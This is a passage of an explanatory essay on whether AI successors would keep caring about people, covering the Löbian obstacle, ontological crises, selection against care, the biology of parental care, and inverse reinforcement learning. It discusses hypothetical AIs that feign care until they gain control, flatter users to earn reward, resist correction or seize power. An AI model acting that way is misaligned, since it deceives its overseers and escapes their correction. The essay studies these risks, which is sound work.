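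Their paper, which Yudkowsky announced in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, is about agents that approve building agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent of this kind might act only when it has proved that the action is safe, and want to build a successor with the same rule. It doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have proved each action safe. It would like to conclude from this that the actions will actually be safe.

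To draw that conclusion, the agent has to assume that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the agent has to trust its own rules, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. Löb showed that a consistent system of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The agent would therefore have to predict all of its successor's actions and prove each one safe in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

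Löb's proof resembles the liar paradox. Let S be a sentence that amounts to "if S has a proof, then X is true". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together, these two proofs give a proof of X. If the system trusts its proofs of X, it can conclude that X is true. It has now shown that if S has a proof, X is true. This is S itself, so the system has proved S, and X is therefore true. Since X could be anything, a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove that any action was safe, including killing everyone.

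An agent can escape the paradox by trusting only successors with weaker rules of proof than its own. But if it starts with 100 levels of rules and each successor has one level fewer, the chain of trust ends after 100 successors. An AI that wanted to become better at reasoning would also be very unlikely to choose to lose reasoning power each time it built a successor.

The obstacle matters less if an AI doesn't insist on proof. People raise children, hire managers and appoint heirs without proving anything about them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* grants that the paper's relevance to building safe AI is "neither obvious nor certain" but defends the work because researchers can at least tell whether a proof succeeds.

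The best reason to want something close to proof that an AI will keep its goals when it rebuilds itself is that small risks add up over many rebuilds. An AI that planned to rebuild itself a billion times, and wanted a 99 percent chance of keeping its goals throughout, could accept only about a one in a hundred billion risk of losing them at each rebuild. Ordinary judgment is nowhere near that reliable. An AI might respond by rebuilding itself less often, or by keeping old versions around to check the new ones.

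The mathematician Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other. They study an agent that chooses each action by asking what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and prove that under certain conditions it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The agent needs to know how it will make its later decisions, but not what they will be.

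One of the conditions rules out cases where the agent works against itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it chooses red the other time, pressing red is worth $3.50 on average and pressing green is worth $3. So it presses red, although pressing green both times would earn the most. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to press green every time, so it doesn't trust itself in Demski and colleagues' sense.

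Demski and colleagues also assume that each rewrite changes only one decision, and that the world doesn't reward or punish agents for how they think. They further assume that the agent either estimates the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew them, or overestimates it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present their results as sketches and call the limits on rewriting "obviously severe". So nobody has yet proved that a realistic AI would trust a cleverer successor, though the Löbian obstacle doesn't show that it couldn't.

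Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change served its existing goals. AI systems that rewrite themselves today use a much cruder method. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes recent coding agents that edit their own code, with a search that favors versions that score higher on software engineering tests. If a new version scored higher but had lost some aim that the tests didn't measure, nothing in such a search would favor the older version.

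### When a goal's terms lose their meaning

An AI could also keep every word of its goal and find that the words no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its account of what exists and how those things behave, and people may have written its goal in those terms. In De Blanc's example, an agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them at all.

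The agent can't use its goal to settle this, because it no longer knows how to interpret the goal. One possible solution is to define goals only in terms of what the agent perceives, since its sensors don't change when its theories do. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the world, and an agent that cares only about its perceptions may manipulate those perceptions.

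He suggests translating the goal instead. Suppose *U* gives a utility to each state in the old theory, and φ converts each state in the new theory into a state in the old one, or into probabilities of several. The agent can then score new states by applying φ and then *U*. To choose φ, he looks for the translation that lets each theory predict the other's results as well as possible. If an agent converts a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action there and converts the answer back, the result should roughly match what the new theory predicts.

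De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, can detect when it is at either end, and has the goal of standing at the right end. Its model is then updated to a corridor with five places. A computer search for the best translation matched the right end of the old corridor with the right end of the new one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end. The middle place of the five had no counterpart in the old corridor, and the translation treated it as about half the second place and half the third.

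The same translation would distort some other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, it would score the second place in the new corridor 1 and the middle place about 0.5, although nothing in its original goal made the middle place half right. De Blanc's method preserved the goal of standing at the right end because the agent's senses distinguish that spot in both theories.

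Care for people looks more like the less convenient goal. An AI might learn what "person" means in a world where each person has one body and one life, then encounter digital copies of people, minds that merge, and simulations too crude to feel anything. When it translates its goal to cover these cases, it could count all of them as partly people. If it gave each crude simulation even a thousandth of a person's weight, it might prefer a million of them to 900 living humans.

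De Blanc presents his method as makeshift and notes that it would take too much computation for large theories. He also points out that people go through ontological crises, and suggests studying how they cope. They often cope well. When physicists learned that tables are mostly empty space, people kept using tables as before. People have found it harder to agree about when a human life begins, or whether someone whose brain has died but whose heart still beats is dead. An AI that learned human concepts from human writing would probably start with the same ability to adjust and the same disagreements.

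### Agents that want incompatible things

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent has a single utility function at each moment. An AI with many learned preferences may have no settled way to weigh them against one another, in which case it has no single objective to preserve.

Omohundro argues that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If you would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis, you could travel in circles forever and never end up better off by your own standards. He expects a self-improving AI to look for such flaws in itself and remove them. But consistency alone doesn't determine which preference the AI should remove.

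For example, suppose an AI would rather help a stranger than upgrade its hardware, would rather upgrade its hardware than finish a report, and would rather finish the report than help the stranger. It can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences:

- If it reverses the one between helping and upgrading, helping ends up in last place.
- If it reverses the one between upgrading and the report, helping ends up second.
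- If it reverses the one between the report and helping, helping comes first.

All three results are equally consistent. People face similar choices. Someone who loves both animals and meat can stop eating meat or decide that animals don't matter so much.

The balance between an AI's care and its competing motives might also shift from day to day. If the AI would make whichever was stronger permanent, the outcome could depend on which was stronger on the day it first became able to rewrite itself. If care was usually stronger, it would probably be stronger on that day too, and the AI might then remove the motives that competed with it. But caring AIs might be slower to take such a drastic step, especially if they had learned from people to distrust sudden changes of character.

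Conflicting goals are less of a threat if the AI has already decided how to trade them off. Suppose it gives 90 percent of its weight to paperclips and 10 percent to people. Judged by those weights, a successor that shares them can always do at least as well as an equally capable one that ignores people. The AI would therefore keep its small concern for people, unless caring made the successor less effective.

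### Selection against care

Caring could put an AI at a disadvantage if rivals that devoted no resources to it grew faster. Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, people who have become software replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the work better, until a productive economy remains but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but work all the time, because those who spend time on love, humor, games and art lose out to those who don't.

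Bostrom considered whether the arts might survive because they are useful. Some human displays may have evolved because they are hard to fake, as when dancing well shows that a person is healthy. Minds that could show their quality by letting others inspect them would not need such displays.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Darwinian reasoning to AI development in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection happens whenever individuals differ, later ones take after earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. It doesn't require sex, genes or a wish to reproduce. AI systems meet these conditions because developers copy and build on the ones that do best. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favor AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

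He also doubts that the usual causes of altruism in nature would make AIs kind to people. Animals often help their relatives, but humans are not an AI's relatives in the sense that matters to selection. Animals also trade favors, but people would have less and less to offer AIs in return. His argument is weaker while people still choose which AIs to build, as breeders choose which dogs to breed.

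A small disadvantage is enough to change a population. Let *p* be the share of agents that care at the start, and suppose care slows their growth by a fraction *s* in each generation. After *n* generations, their share is

*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

Suppose that 99 percent of agents care and that caring slows their growth by 1 percent. After 100 generations, 97 percent of agents still care, so the decline might be hard to notice. After about 460 generations, the two kinds are equally common, and after 1,000, only about 0.4 percent care, even though no agent has changed its goals. If a generation of AIs lasted a week, 1,000 generations would take about 19 years.

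The outcome depends heavily on the size of the disadvantage, which nobody knows. If care slowed growth by only 0.1 percent, 97 percent of agents would still care after 1,000 generations. If care increased growth by 1 percent, perhaps because caring agents were easier to trust, they could grow from 1 percent of the population to more than 99 percent.

The number of caring agents can also grow while their share falls. If careless agents grow by 5 percent in a generation, caring ones still grow by about 4 percent. Even a tiny share could be enough to keep humans alive, since that might take less than a billionth of a successor civilization's resources, by Greenblatt's estimate. In the example, caring agents would still control more than that for about 2,500 generations. But they would have to hold on to those resources while vastly outnumbered by agents that might want them.

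New caring agents could also replace some of those that were outcompeted. If one in a thousand systems built by careless agents turned out to care, the caring share would settle at about 10 percent instead of falling toward zero. Biologists find the same balance between harmful mutations and the selection that removes them.

Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss, and that this would require what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making power at the top. Such a power could, for example, tax careless agents until they also grew 1 percent more slowly, which would keep the caring share at 99 percent. A single AI that took control of the future could do this too, if it had that goal. It would also have no outside rivals to force it to stop caring, though its own parts might still compete with one another.

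### Competing first and caring later

The calculation assumes that caring agents spend resources on care while they are still competing. Far-sighted agents could do better by waiting. An agent that wants people to flourish over the next billion years can first grow as fast as its uncaring rivals, then spend resources on its values once there is nothing left to compete for. Waiting would also let it do more good, since resources that grow by 5 percent per generation increase more than a hundredfold in 100 generations.

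People who are already alive can't wait that long, but looking after them might slow an agent's growth too little to matter. If it slowed growth by a billionth in each generation, the agent would be only about a millionth behind its rivals after 1,000 generations. Competition would then remove only care that can't be delayed and that slows growth substantially.

This reply assumes that an agent can bind its successors with little effort. The agent that uses the resources may be a thousandth-generation descendant of the one that made the plan, and it has to want the same things. A caring agent must therefore check each new design. A rival that wants its successors to be powerful, whatever else they value, can skip most of the checking. If the checks slow growth by 1 percent in each generation, the share of caring agents falls from 99 percent to 0.4 percent after a thousand generations, just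 as before, even though they have not yet used any resources on care.

Agents could check their successors less thoroughly, but then some successors would stop caring. Suppose a thorough check slows growth by 1 percent and catches every fault, while a lighter check slows growth by 0.2 percent and lets one successor in 200 stop caring. After 1,000 generations, agents that use the lighter check will have about 20 times as many caring descendants as those that use the thorough one. Competition would therefore favor agents that tolerate some drift in their values, though rivals that checked nothing would still outgrow both groups.

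The central question in this dispute is how hard it would be to bind a successor to its predecessor's goals. Software has one great advantage over living things here, because a computer can compare two files bit by bit with very little computation. An AI that only made exact copies of itself could keep its values for a very long time. Even so, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, predicts that an agent with many copies will still want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. Copies that went on learning in different places might well diverge.

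Preserving goals would take the most effort when an agent switched to an unfamiliar kind of mind, because it would have to predict a cleverer successor and translate its goals into new terms. Researchers have only begun to measure how today's models choose or shape their successors. Agents would be most tempted to skip the checks when they could seize unclaimed territory or try a powerful new design. Once everything had an owner, a careful agent would have less to lose by taking its time.

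In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Carlsmith says the problem is hardest if good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. He compares their rivals to locusts, which grow for the sake of growing. But agents with almost any other goal would also be at a disadvantage if they insisted that their successors share it. A paperclip maximizer that wanted its successors to love paperclips would have to check its designs as carefully as an agent that loved people. Long competition would therefore make a universe full of paperclips less likely, without making care any more likely.

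Selection would favor agents disposed to spread, and any of their other traits that helped them or did them no harm would persist too. Every living thing descends from organisms selected this way, and some animals sacrifice a great deal to feed and defend their young. Selection can therefore produce such care, but these animals direct it mostly to offspring that carry their own genes.

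## Evidence from biology: how parental and filial care arose

A gene that makes animals look after their young can spread even if it shortens the parents' lives, because the young are likely to carry copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, extended this reasoning from offspring to all relatives. Biologists sum up his result as Hamilton's rule, which says that help tends to spread when

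*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited a copy of any one of the helper's genes. It is one half between parent and child or between full siblings, and one quarter between grandparent and grandchild.

Suppose a gene makes a mother feed her current child more, and as a result she later has one fewer child. If the extra food lets the current child raise three more offspring, *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gives up, so the gene spreads. Counting copies of the gene gives the same answer. The child she gives up would have had a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so she loses half a copy on average. Each extra grandchild has a one in four chance, so three add three quarters of a copy.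 If the food led to only one extra grandchild, she would lose half a copy and gain a quarter, and the gene would become rarer.

The rule describes which behavior spreads, and it works even if animals don't want their genes to spread. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton wrote only that an animal "will seem to value" others according to how closely related they are. Animals can't inspect one another's genes, so they rely on rough cues. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after their own hatch, but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks have begun to wander. Noddies, a kind of tern, nest in trees and never learn to recognize their young. Hamilton was less comfortable with emperor penguins, which eagerly foster other birds' chicks after losing their own.

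Field studies support the rule as a guide to average behavior. *Variation in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species* compares bird species in which some adults help raise others' young, and finds that helpers do more in species where they are more closely related to the brood. But in the species described in *Biased escorts*, the sex of the young explained which ones received help, rather than their relatedness to the helper.

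According to *What are the benefits of parental care?*, parental care has evolved independently many times. This gives some support to Christiano's view that kindness has many sources. But in every case, care spread because parents who gave it left more descendants.

### How a mouse becomes a mother

Selection changes behavior by changing brains, and in mice researchers can watch a single animal go from ignoring pups to caring for them. Most wild female mice that have never mated kill pups. Laboratory females are less aggressive toward pups, and some care for them without ever having been pregnant.

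In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) tested female mice with pups before, during and after pregnancy. The mice took about eight minutes on average to carry a pup back to the nest before pregnancy, but about 40 seconds by day 18, late in pregnancy. Most of the changes in their behavior remained a month after they gave birth. Practice with pups doesn't explain this, because females without ovaries met pups on a similar schedule and didn't change in the same way, and females that first met pups on day 18 also looked after them.

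The team then looked for the cause in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the brain. About a fifth of the neurons there produce a signaling molecule called galanin. In these neurons alone, Ammari and colleagues deleted the receptor for either estradiol or progesterone, two pregnancy hormones. The mice still became pregnant and approached pups as quickly as other mice did, but they did not become more parental, even after giving birth. In normal mice, progesterone gives the neurons more incoming connections. Estradiol lowers their baseline activity and makes them easier to excite, so their response to a pup stands out.

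Deleting either receptor blocked the change, whether the team deleted it throughout the region or only in the galanin neurons, though the groups were small (5 to 13 mice each). This is good evidence that care does not come from intelligence alone. Greater intelligence is not a plausible explanation for a twelvefold change in 18 days, and the mice without the receptors could still find a pup.

Other parts of the brain work against care. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026), a review, describes neurons that promote attacks on pups and neurons in the medial preoptic area that promote care. Each group inhibits the other, and an animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between them. Pups must also become rewarding. *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell* (Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell, 2024) explains that the hormone oxytocin helps turn pups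 from repellent to attractive, and that mouse mothers without its receptor abandon their first litters. Female rats will press a lever to get pups, and Jamieson and Kohl report that they can press more often for pups than for cocaine.

None of this proves that a mouse cares in the strict sense of having another's welfare as a final goal. It may want pups in its nest much as it wants food, without any idea of how they are doing. Human parents can think about what their children want and give up contact with them for the children's good. A machine with the mouse's motive might collect people and keep them close.

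Mice can also learn to look after pups by watching others. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, let virgin females watch a mother carry pups back to her nest 40 times over four days. Of 19 that watched through a transparent barrier, 12 began retrieving pups themselves, compared with 2 of 18 behind an opaque one.

The mice seem to have needed more than examples, which complicates the hope some people have that AIs will pick up care from human examples in a similar way. Only 3 of 10 virgins that lacked the oxytocin receptor learned by watching, though with so few animals the difference from 12 of 19 could be chance. The result was clearer when the team blocked oxytocin receptors in the part of the brain that processes pups' cries. Of those mice, 2 of 10 learned, compared with 7 of 9 that received salt water.

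The virgin animals probably already had most of what they needed to care for young. Mothers, fathers and unrelated helpers can all do so, and Jamieson and Kohl infer that they use the same basic brain circuit, which hormones or experience can switch on. We don't know whether learning from human writing gives an AI anything similar that examples could switch on.

### Why offspring rarely look after their parents

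Care between a mother and her child is unequal because the benefit differs by direction. Relatedness alone would predict equal care, since it is the same both ways. A mother who feeds her daughter may gain many grandchildren, but a daughter who feeds a mother past childbearing age gains no brothers or sisters. In that case *b* is zero, so even a small loss to the daughter is too much unless her mother is useful in some other way.

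If the mother can still breed, the daughter may benefit from helping her. A full sibling is as closely related to the daughter as her own child would be, so by Hamilton's rule, selection favors giving up one child if that lets her parents raise three more. This is one route to cooperative breeding, in which other members of the group, often grown offspring, regularly help parents raise young. Jamieson and Kohl estimate that 10 to 20 percent of mammal species are cooperative breeders. Fathers help with the young in only 3 to 5 percent of mammal species.

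These helpers benefit their parents, but they mostly give food and protection to the young. They also have other reasons to help. In the fairy-wrens studied in *Best of both worlds?*, helpers fed nestlings more than twice as often when the breeding pair consisted of a relative and a potential mate as when both were relatives. When neither was a relative, they didn't feed the nestlings at all. A bird motivated only by devotion to its parents would not work less when both were there to benefit.

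In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but that offspring care for their parents in only a few species. They link human filial regard to cooperative breeding and list the conditions that they think produced it:

- Human ancestors invested heavily in their young, because they were mammals and because large brains made for long childhoods.
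- They lived in groups, which helped them to fend off predators, hunt large animals, share meat and learn skills from one another.
- Young people could be useful before they were fully grown, for instance by minding children.
- Old people could also look after children and pass on vital knowledge.
- People who cared for their parents therefore left more descendants, and cultures that encouraged such care did better.

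The zoological literature supports most of this, but cooperative breeding is too common to explain filial regard by itself, because most species that practice it are not known for looking after old parents. Humans also support parents who can no longer have children, and that requires the old to be useful.

Garay, Számadó and colleagues (2018), in *Caring for parents*, worked out how useful. They modeled families in which adults give some of their resources to parents past childbearing, who then help with the grandchildren. In a simple version of the model, this support spreads if

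*a* × *p* × (*h* − *g*) > *s*.

Here *s* is a child's chance of survival without a grandparent's help, and *p* is a parent's chance of survival. A grandparent's chance of survival is *g* without support and up to *h* with it. The term *a* measures how much a grandparent's help benefits the children.

One of their examples uses survival rates of 0.45 for children, 0.62 for parents and 0.25 for grandparents. If support could raise the grandparents' rate to 0.85, *a* would have to exceed about 1.2. If support could raise it only to 0.35, *a* would have to exceed about 7.3, so grandparents would have to be six times as useful. Garay and colleagues think human grandparents became valuable enough largely by teaching. They find it "hardly surprising" that such support is rare, since it can evolve only in a species whose members live on after they stop breeding.

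Arnot and Mace (2021), in *An evolutionary perspective on kin care directed up the generations*, tested a prediction of this model on 934 British women aged 55 or 56 who had both a living parent and a grandchild. If people help their parents to free themselves to have more children, women should help less once they can no longer have children. After adjusting for work, education, the parents' ages and other factors, they found that women who had stopped menstruating spent about 35 percent less time helping their parents and 55 percent more time looking after grandchildren than women who were still menstruating.

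The result about parents is fragile. Before the adjustments, women who had stopped menstruating helped their parents more than the rest did, with a median of two hours a week compared with one. A statistical model without menstruation as a variable fitted the data on parents almost as well. Women of 55 rarely have more babies whether or not they still menstruate, and having a job made a much bigger difference to how much women helped. Arnot and Mace knew of only one evolutionary model of care for the elderly, that of Garay and colleagues, and note that researchers have seldom studied such care in evolutionary terms. The claim that filial regard is rare among animals is therefore plausible, but it seems to rest more on a lack of reported cases than on any count of species.

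Yudkowsky and Soares say that none of their conditions is likely to hold for AI. This is a little too strong, because today's AIs learn by imitation and are useful from the start. Developers also help produce the next generation of AIs, somewhat as grandparents did for human families. But a successor could build its own successors without people, so it would not need to keep its makers alive for their help.

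The rarity of filial regard in nature is weaker evidence about AIs that people deliberately design. Parents and offspring can disagree about how much the offspring should help. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* models families in which older offspring can help raise younger ones, and the condition for help to spread depends on whether the mother or the offspring control it. A mother is equally related to all her young, so she gains whenever the younger ones gain more than the helper loses. The helper is only half as related to a full sibling as to itself, so its own genes gain only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

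If an offspring helps its younger siblings and so has one fewer offspring of its own while they have one and a half more, the mother's genes benefit but the helper's lose out. Offspring often have some control over what they do, which limits how far selection can make them serve their parents. AI developers have far more control over what an AI is like than any animal has over its young. They could reward filial regard in training even if it would never have evolved, though the AI might learn something else.

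### Evolution as a precedent for training

Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to a training process that rewarded humans for leaving descendants. It produced creatures that care about many things connected with having descendants but hardly at all about having as many as possible. In AI terms, the training objective did not become the learned goal. Heylighen explains that animals evolve internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. A stand-in only has to work well enough in the conditions in which it evolves, so people now eat sweet things until they become ill and use contraception to have sex without having children.

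Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar if developers train an AI to love its "parents". It might learn to want things that usually go with filial love, and then get them in ways no loving child would choose. For example, it might keep people alive against their will, or give the last generation a fairly comfortable home but stop them from having children.

In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Joe Carlsmith replies that natural selection faced a limit that AI developers don't. It couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. It could only make them want things they could already recognize, such as sweetness, sex and babies. Language models learn human concepts from human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so training can, at least in principle, give them honesty or helpfulness itself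 as a goal.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he claims that having the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape the AI's motives. He thinks the behavior of today's models somewhat supports this. It seems a good reason to expect training to hit its target better than evolution did, but it doesn't show how much better. People now understand what genes are, and hardly anyone has responded by trying to have as many descendants as possible. By the time they acquired the concept, they already wanted other things. An AI that learned the concept of care first might avoid this problem, unless training rewarded something easier to learn, such as appearing to care.

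Evolution also shaped human minds indirectly, by selecting genes, and each person's brain then learned from that person's experiences. Someone who grows up today surrounded by ice cream learns different tastes from someone who grew up on the savanna, so differences between them don't show what happens when a mind that has finished learning meets new conditions. Training, by contrast, adjusts an AI directly, and developers can correct many bad habits when they see them.

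This makes ice cream a poorer guide than contraception to how AIs will behave after training. In the 1960s, millions of adult women whose desires had formed before the contraceptive pill existed began taking it, which let them separate sex from pregnancy. An AI successor would encounter many more new options after training.

Carlsmith thinks that the motives of AIs built with present methods will probably turn out to be strange in important ways. He is nevertheless more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, mainly because he doesn't want to build an AI that pursues its own long-term goals for the world. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could be safe even if its motives were odd, much as an image classifier can recognize cats reliably without seeing them as people do. But his hope is about keeping AIs from taking control, so it applies less to a successor, which would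 already have control and would act on whatever motives it had.

Human history also gives some grounds for hope, because some of our final goals have outlasted the conditions that produced them, which is what value transfer requires. Parents want their children to be happy, and many would still want this if they learned that their children would never have children. People adopt unrelated babies and love them as their own. Garay and colleagues suggest that people may have inherited a tendency to honor their parents that persists even where it no longer helps anyone leave more descendants.

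Parental and filial care, like contraception, exist because natural selection failed to make people pursue only its training objective, the spread of their genes. If it had succeeded, parents would value their children merely as a means to that end, which isn't care in the strict sense. So a process indifferent to care produced it while rewarding something else. Developers can at least try to produce care on purpose, which should improve the odds of getting it.

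But it is hard to say how likely human care was to evolve. People who approve of how human values turned out are judging by those same values, and a species that valued only conquest might be just as pleased with its own evolution. Human care is also only one example. Parental care evolved separately many times, but those cases don't settle the question because the carers were looking after their own descendants. Researchers have to study AI training directly to estimate how likely it is to produce care.

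The animal experiments are more useful for showing what care requires. Mice need particular hormones, receptors and neural connections before they will look after pups, and a mouse that lacks one of these can remain indifferent to pups it can easily find. An AI might come to care by a different route, but something in its design or training would have to make it care. Hinton's appeal to the bond between mother and infant and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's plan to copy human social instincts are both attempts to supply that cause.

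## Proposals to build in parental care or love, and what they would require

Plans to make a successor care about people all aim at value transfer, and anyone who attempts that has to meet at least six requirements:

- They have to say what the AI should care about, clearly enough that a clever machine can't satisfy the words and miss the point.
- They need a training signal that scores care higher than behavior that only looks caring.
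- The care has to carry over from training, where the AI has little power, to a world that it runs.
- The care has to last while the AI learns, rewrites itself and builds other AIs.
- The builders need a way to check whether they have succeeded before they lose the power to act on the answer.
- They need room for correction, since they will probably get something wrong the first time.

A good training signal for care is hard to find because people enjoy some things that only resemble care. Suppose an AI that helps old people at home earns a point whenever a client reports feeling well looked after. An AI that cares about its clients sometimes nags them to see a doctor, so it earns 95 points out of 100, while one that flatters them earns 98. Training will then favor the flatterer, even though the designers wanted care.

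Checking whether an AI cares is also hard, because its builders cannot give it control of the planet as a test and be sure of getting that control back. If an AI behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, they can be about 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 3 in 1,000 situations of the same kind. But controlling the planet is a different kind of situation, and an AI that was only pretending to care would have good reason to behave well until it had that control.

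Lasting care and room for correction also pull against each other, since an agent that preserves its goals resists correction.

### Why watching people isn't enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way for an AI to learn what people value. The AI watches what someone does and infers the rewards they seem to be seeking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone can't determine those rewards for people who make mistakes, however long the AI watches.

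In their model, a person has a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and muddle. An observer can learn π and wants to find *R*, but knows only that

*p*(*R*) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the person wants.

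For example, suppose a mother feeds her baby whenever he cries at night. Score her two options, feeding him and ignoring him, between −1 and 1. At least three accounts fit what she does:

| What she wants | Feeding | Ignoring | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby to be well | 1 | −1 | Picks the option she scores highest |
| The baby to suffer | −1 | 1 | Always blunders into the option she scores lowest |
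| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Feeds him by reflex |

All three accounts predict what happens each night equally well. But an AI trying to help her get what she wants would warm the milk if it accepted the first account and hide it if it accepted the second.

If the AI couldn't decide between those two, it might toss a coin. Its average score would then be 0. The best possible score is 1, so it would lose 1 point on average, while the worst possible choice would lose 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that whatever an AI in this position does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

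Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out absurd accounts of the mother. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can turn a sensible account of her into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to what she wants and one to how she chooses. The account in which she wants nothing is among the shortest, since it only has to list what she does. A sensible account has to record exactly how biased she is and in what ways, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible accounts are longer than absurd ones, though they haven't proved this part.

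People regularly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observation. An AI would need the same assumptions. A language model could learn many of them from human writing, where people often explain what they wanted and where they went wrong. But its designers would have to decide how much weight it should give those explanations, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions they are asked.

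People face the same difficulty when they observe an AI. An AI that looks after its users may care about them, may do it by something like reflex, or may want something else and expect kindness to help it get that for now. Its behavior may not show which is true until it gains power. Examining its internals might, because that would give evidence about the planner as well as the policy.

### Pointing at what people want

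An AI that read people's wishes correctly would still need a goal that referred to those wishes. Listing human values one by one is risky because the list may leave something out, and an AI could pursue even a listed value in a harmful way. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize human happiness. It might put electrodes in people's brains to keep them in drooling bliss. Bostrom calls this a perverse instantiation, which means following the letter of an instruction while violating its spirit.

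With indirect specification, designers don't need the list. They point to something the AI can find out, such as what people meant, and make acting on it the AI's goal. In September 2026, Hinton gave an example of the ability this requires (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, he said, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. This helps only if the AI's goal is to do what people meant. Hinton added that the main concern of today's AIs is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being.

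"Do what we mean" also gives poor guidance when people mean harm, contradict one another or haven't thought about the matter. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition to handle these cases. The AI would work out what each person would want if they knew the relevant facts, had thought longer and more clearly, and were more like the person they wish to be. A man who wants revenge but wishes he were less vindictive would count as wanting it less. The AI would also consider what people would want if they had shared more of their lives with one another. It would then act only where these improved wishes agreed, and leave the rest open.

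This allows for moral progress, and it would stop whoever built the AI from imposing their values on everyone else. It might also reduce the pressure to build one first, if each group trusted that its rivals' AI would follow the same rule.

Prinzing doubts that even a superintelligence could simulate wiser versions of 8 billion people. Bostrom answers that it could make a good guess, since wiser people would surely prefer rich and happy lives to sitting in pain on stools in a dark room. Prinzing wants far more precision when so much is at stake, and he points out that nobody has an example of an extrapolated volition for an AI to learn from.

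He also expects little agreement between groups such as religious fundamentalists and militant atheists, however wise they became. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a plan, everyone would accept only about one plan in 3,000. A looser rule, such as agreement among most people, would let the AI do more, but some people would live under values they rejected even on reflection.

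### Love as a final goal

Prinzing would instead give the AI the final goal of loving humanity. The AI would start at roughly human-level intelligence and study what love involves as it became more intelligent. He means the love between close friends or relatives, and the compassion people feel for someone in need, rather than romance. He cites studies in which people found it very contradictory to say that one person loves another without being invested in the other's well-being for that person's own sake. Such investment is close to care in the strict sense.

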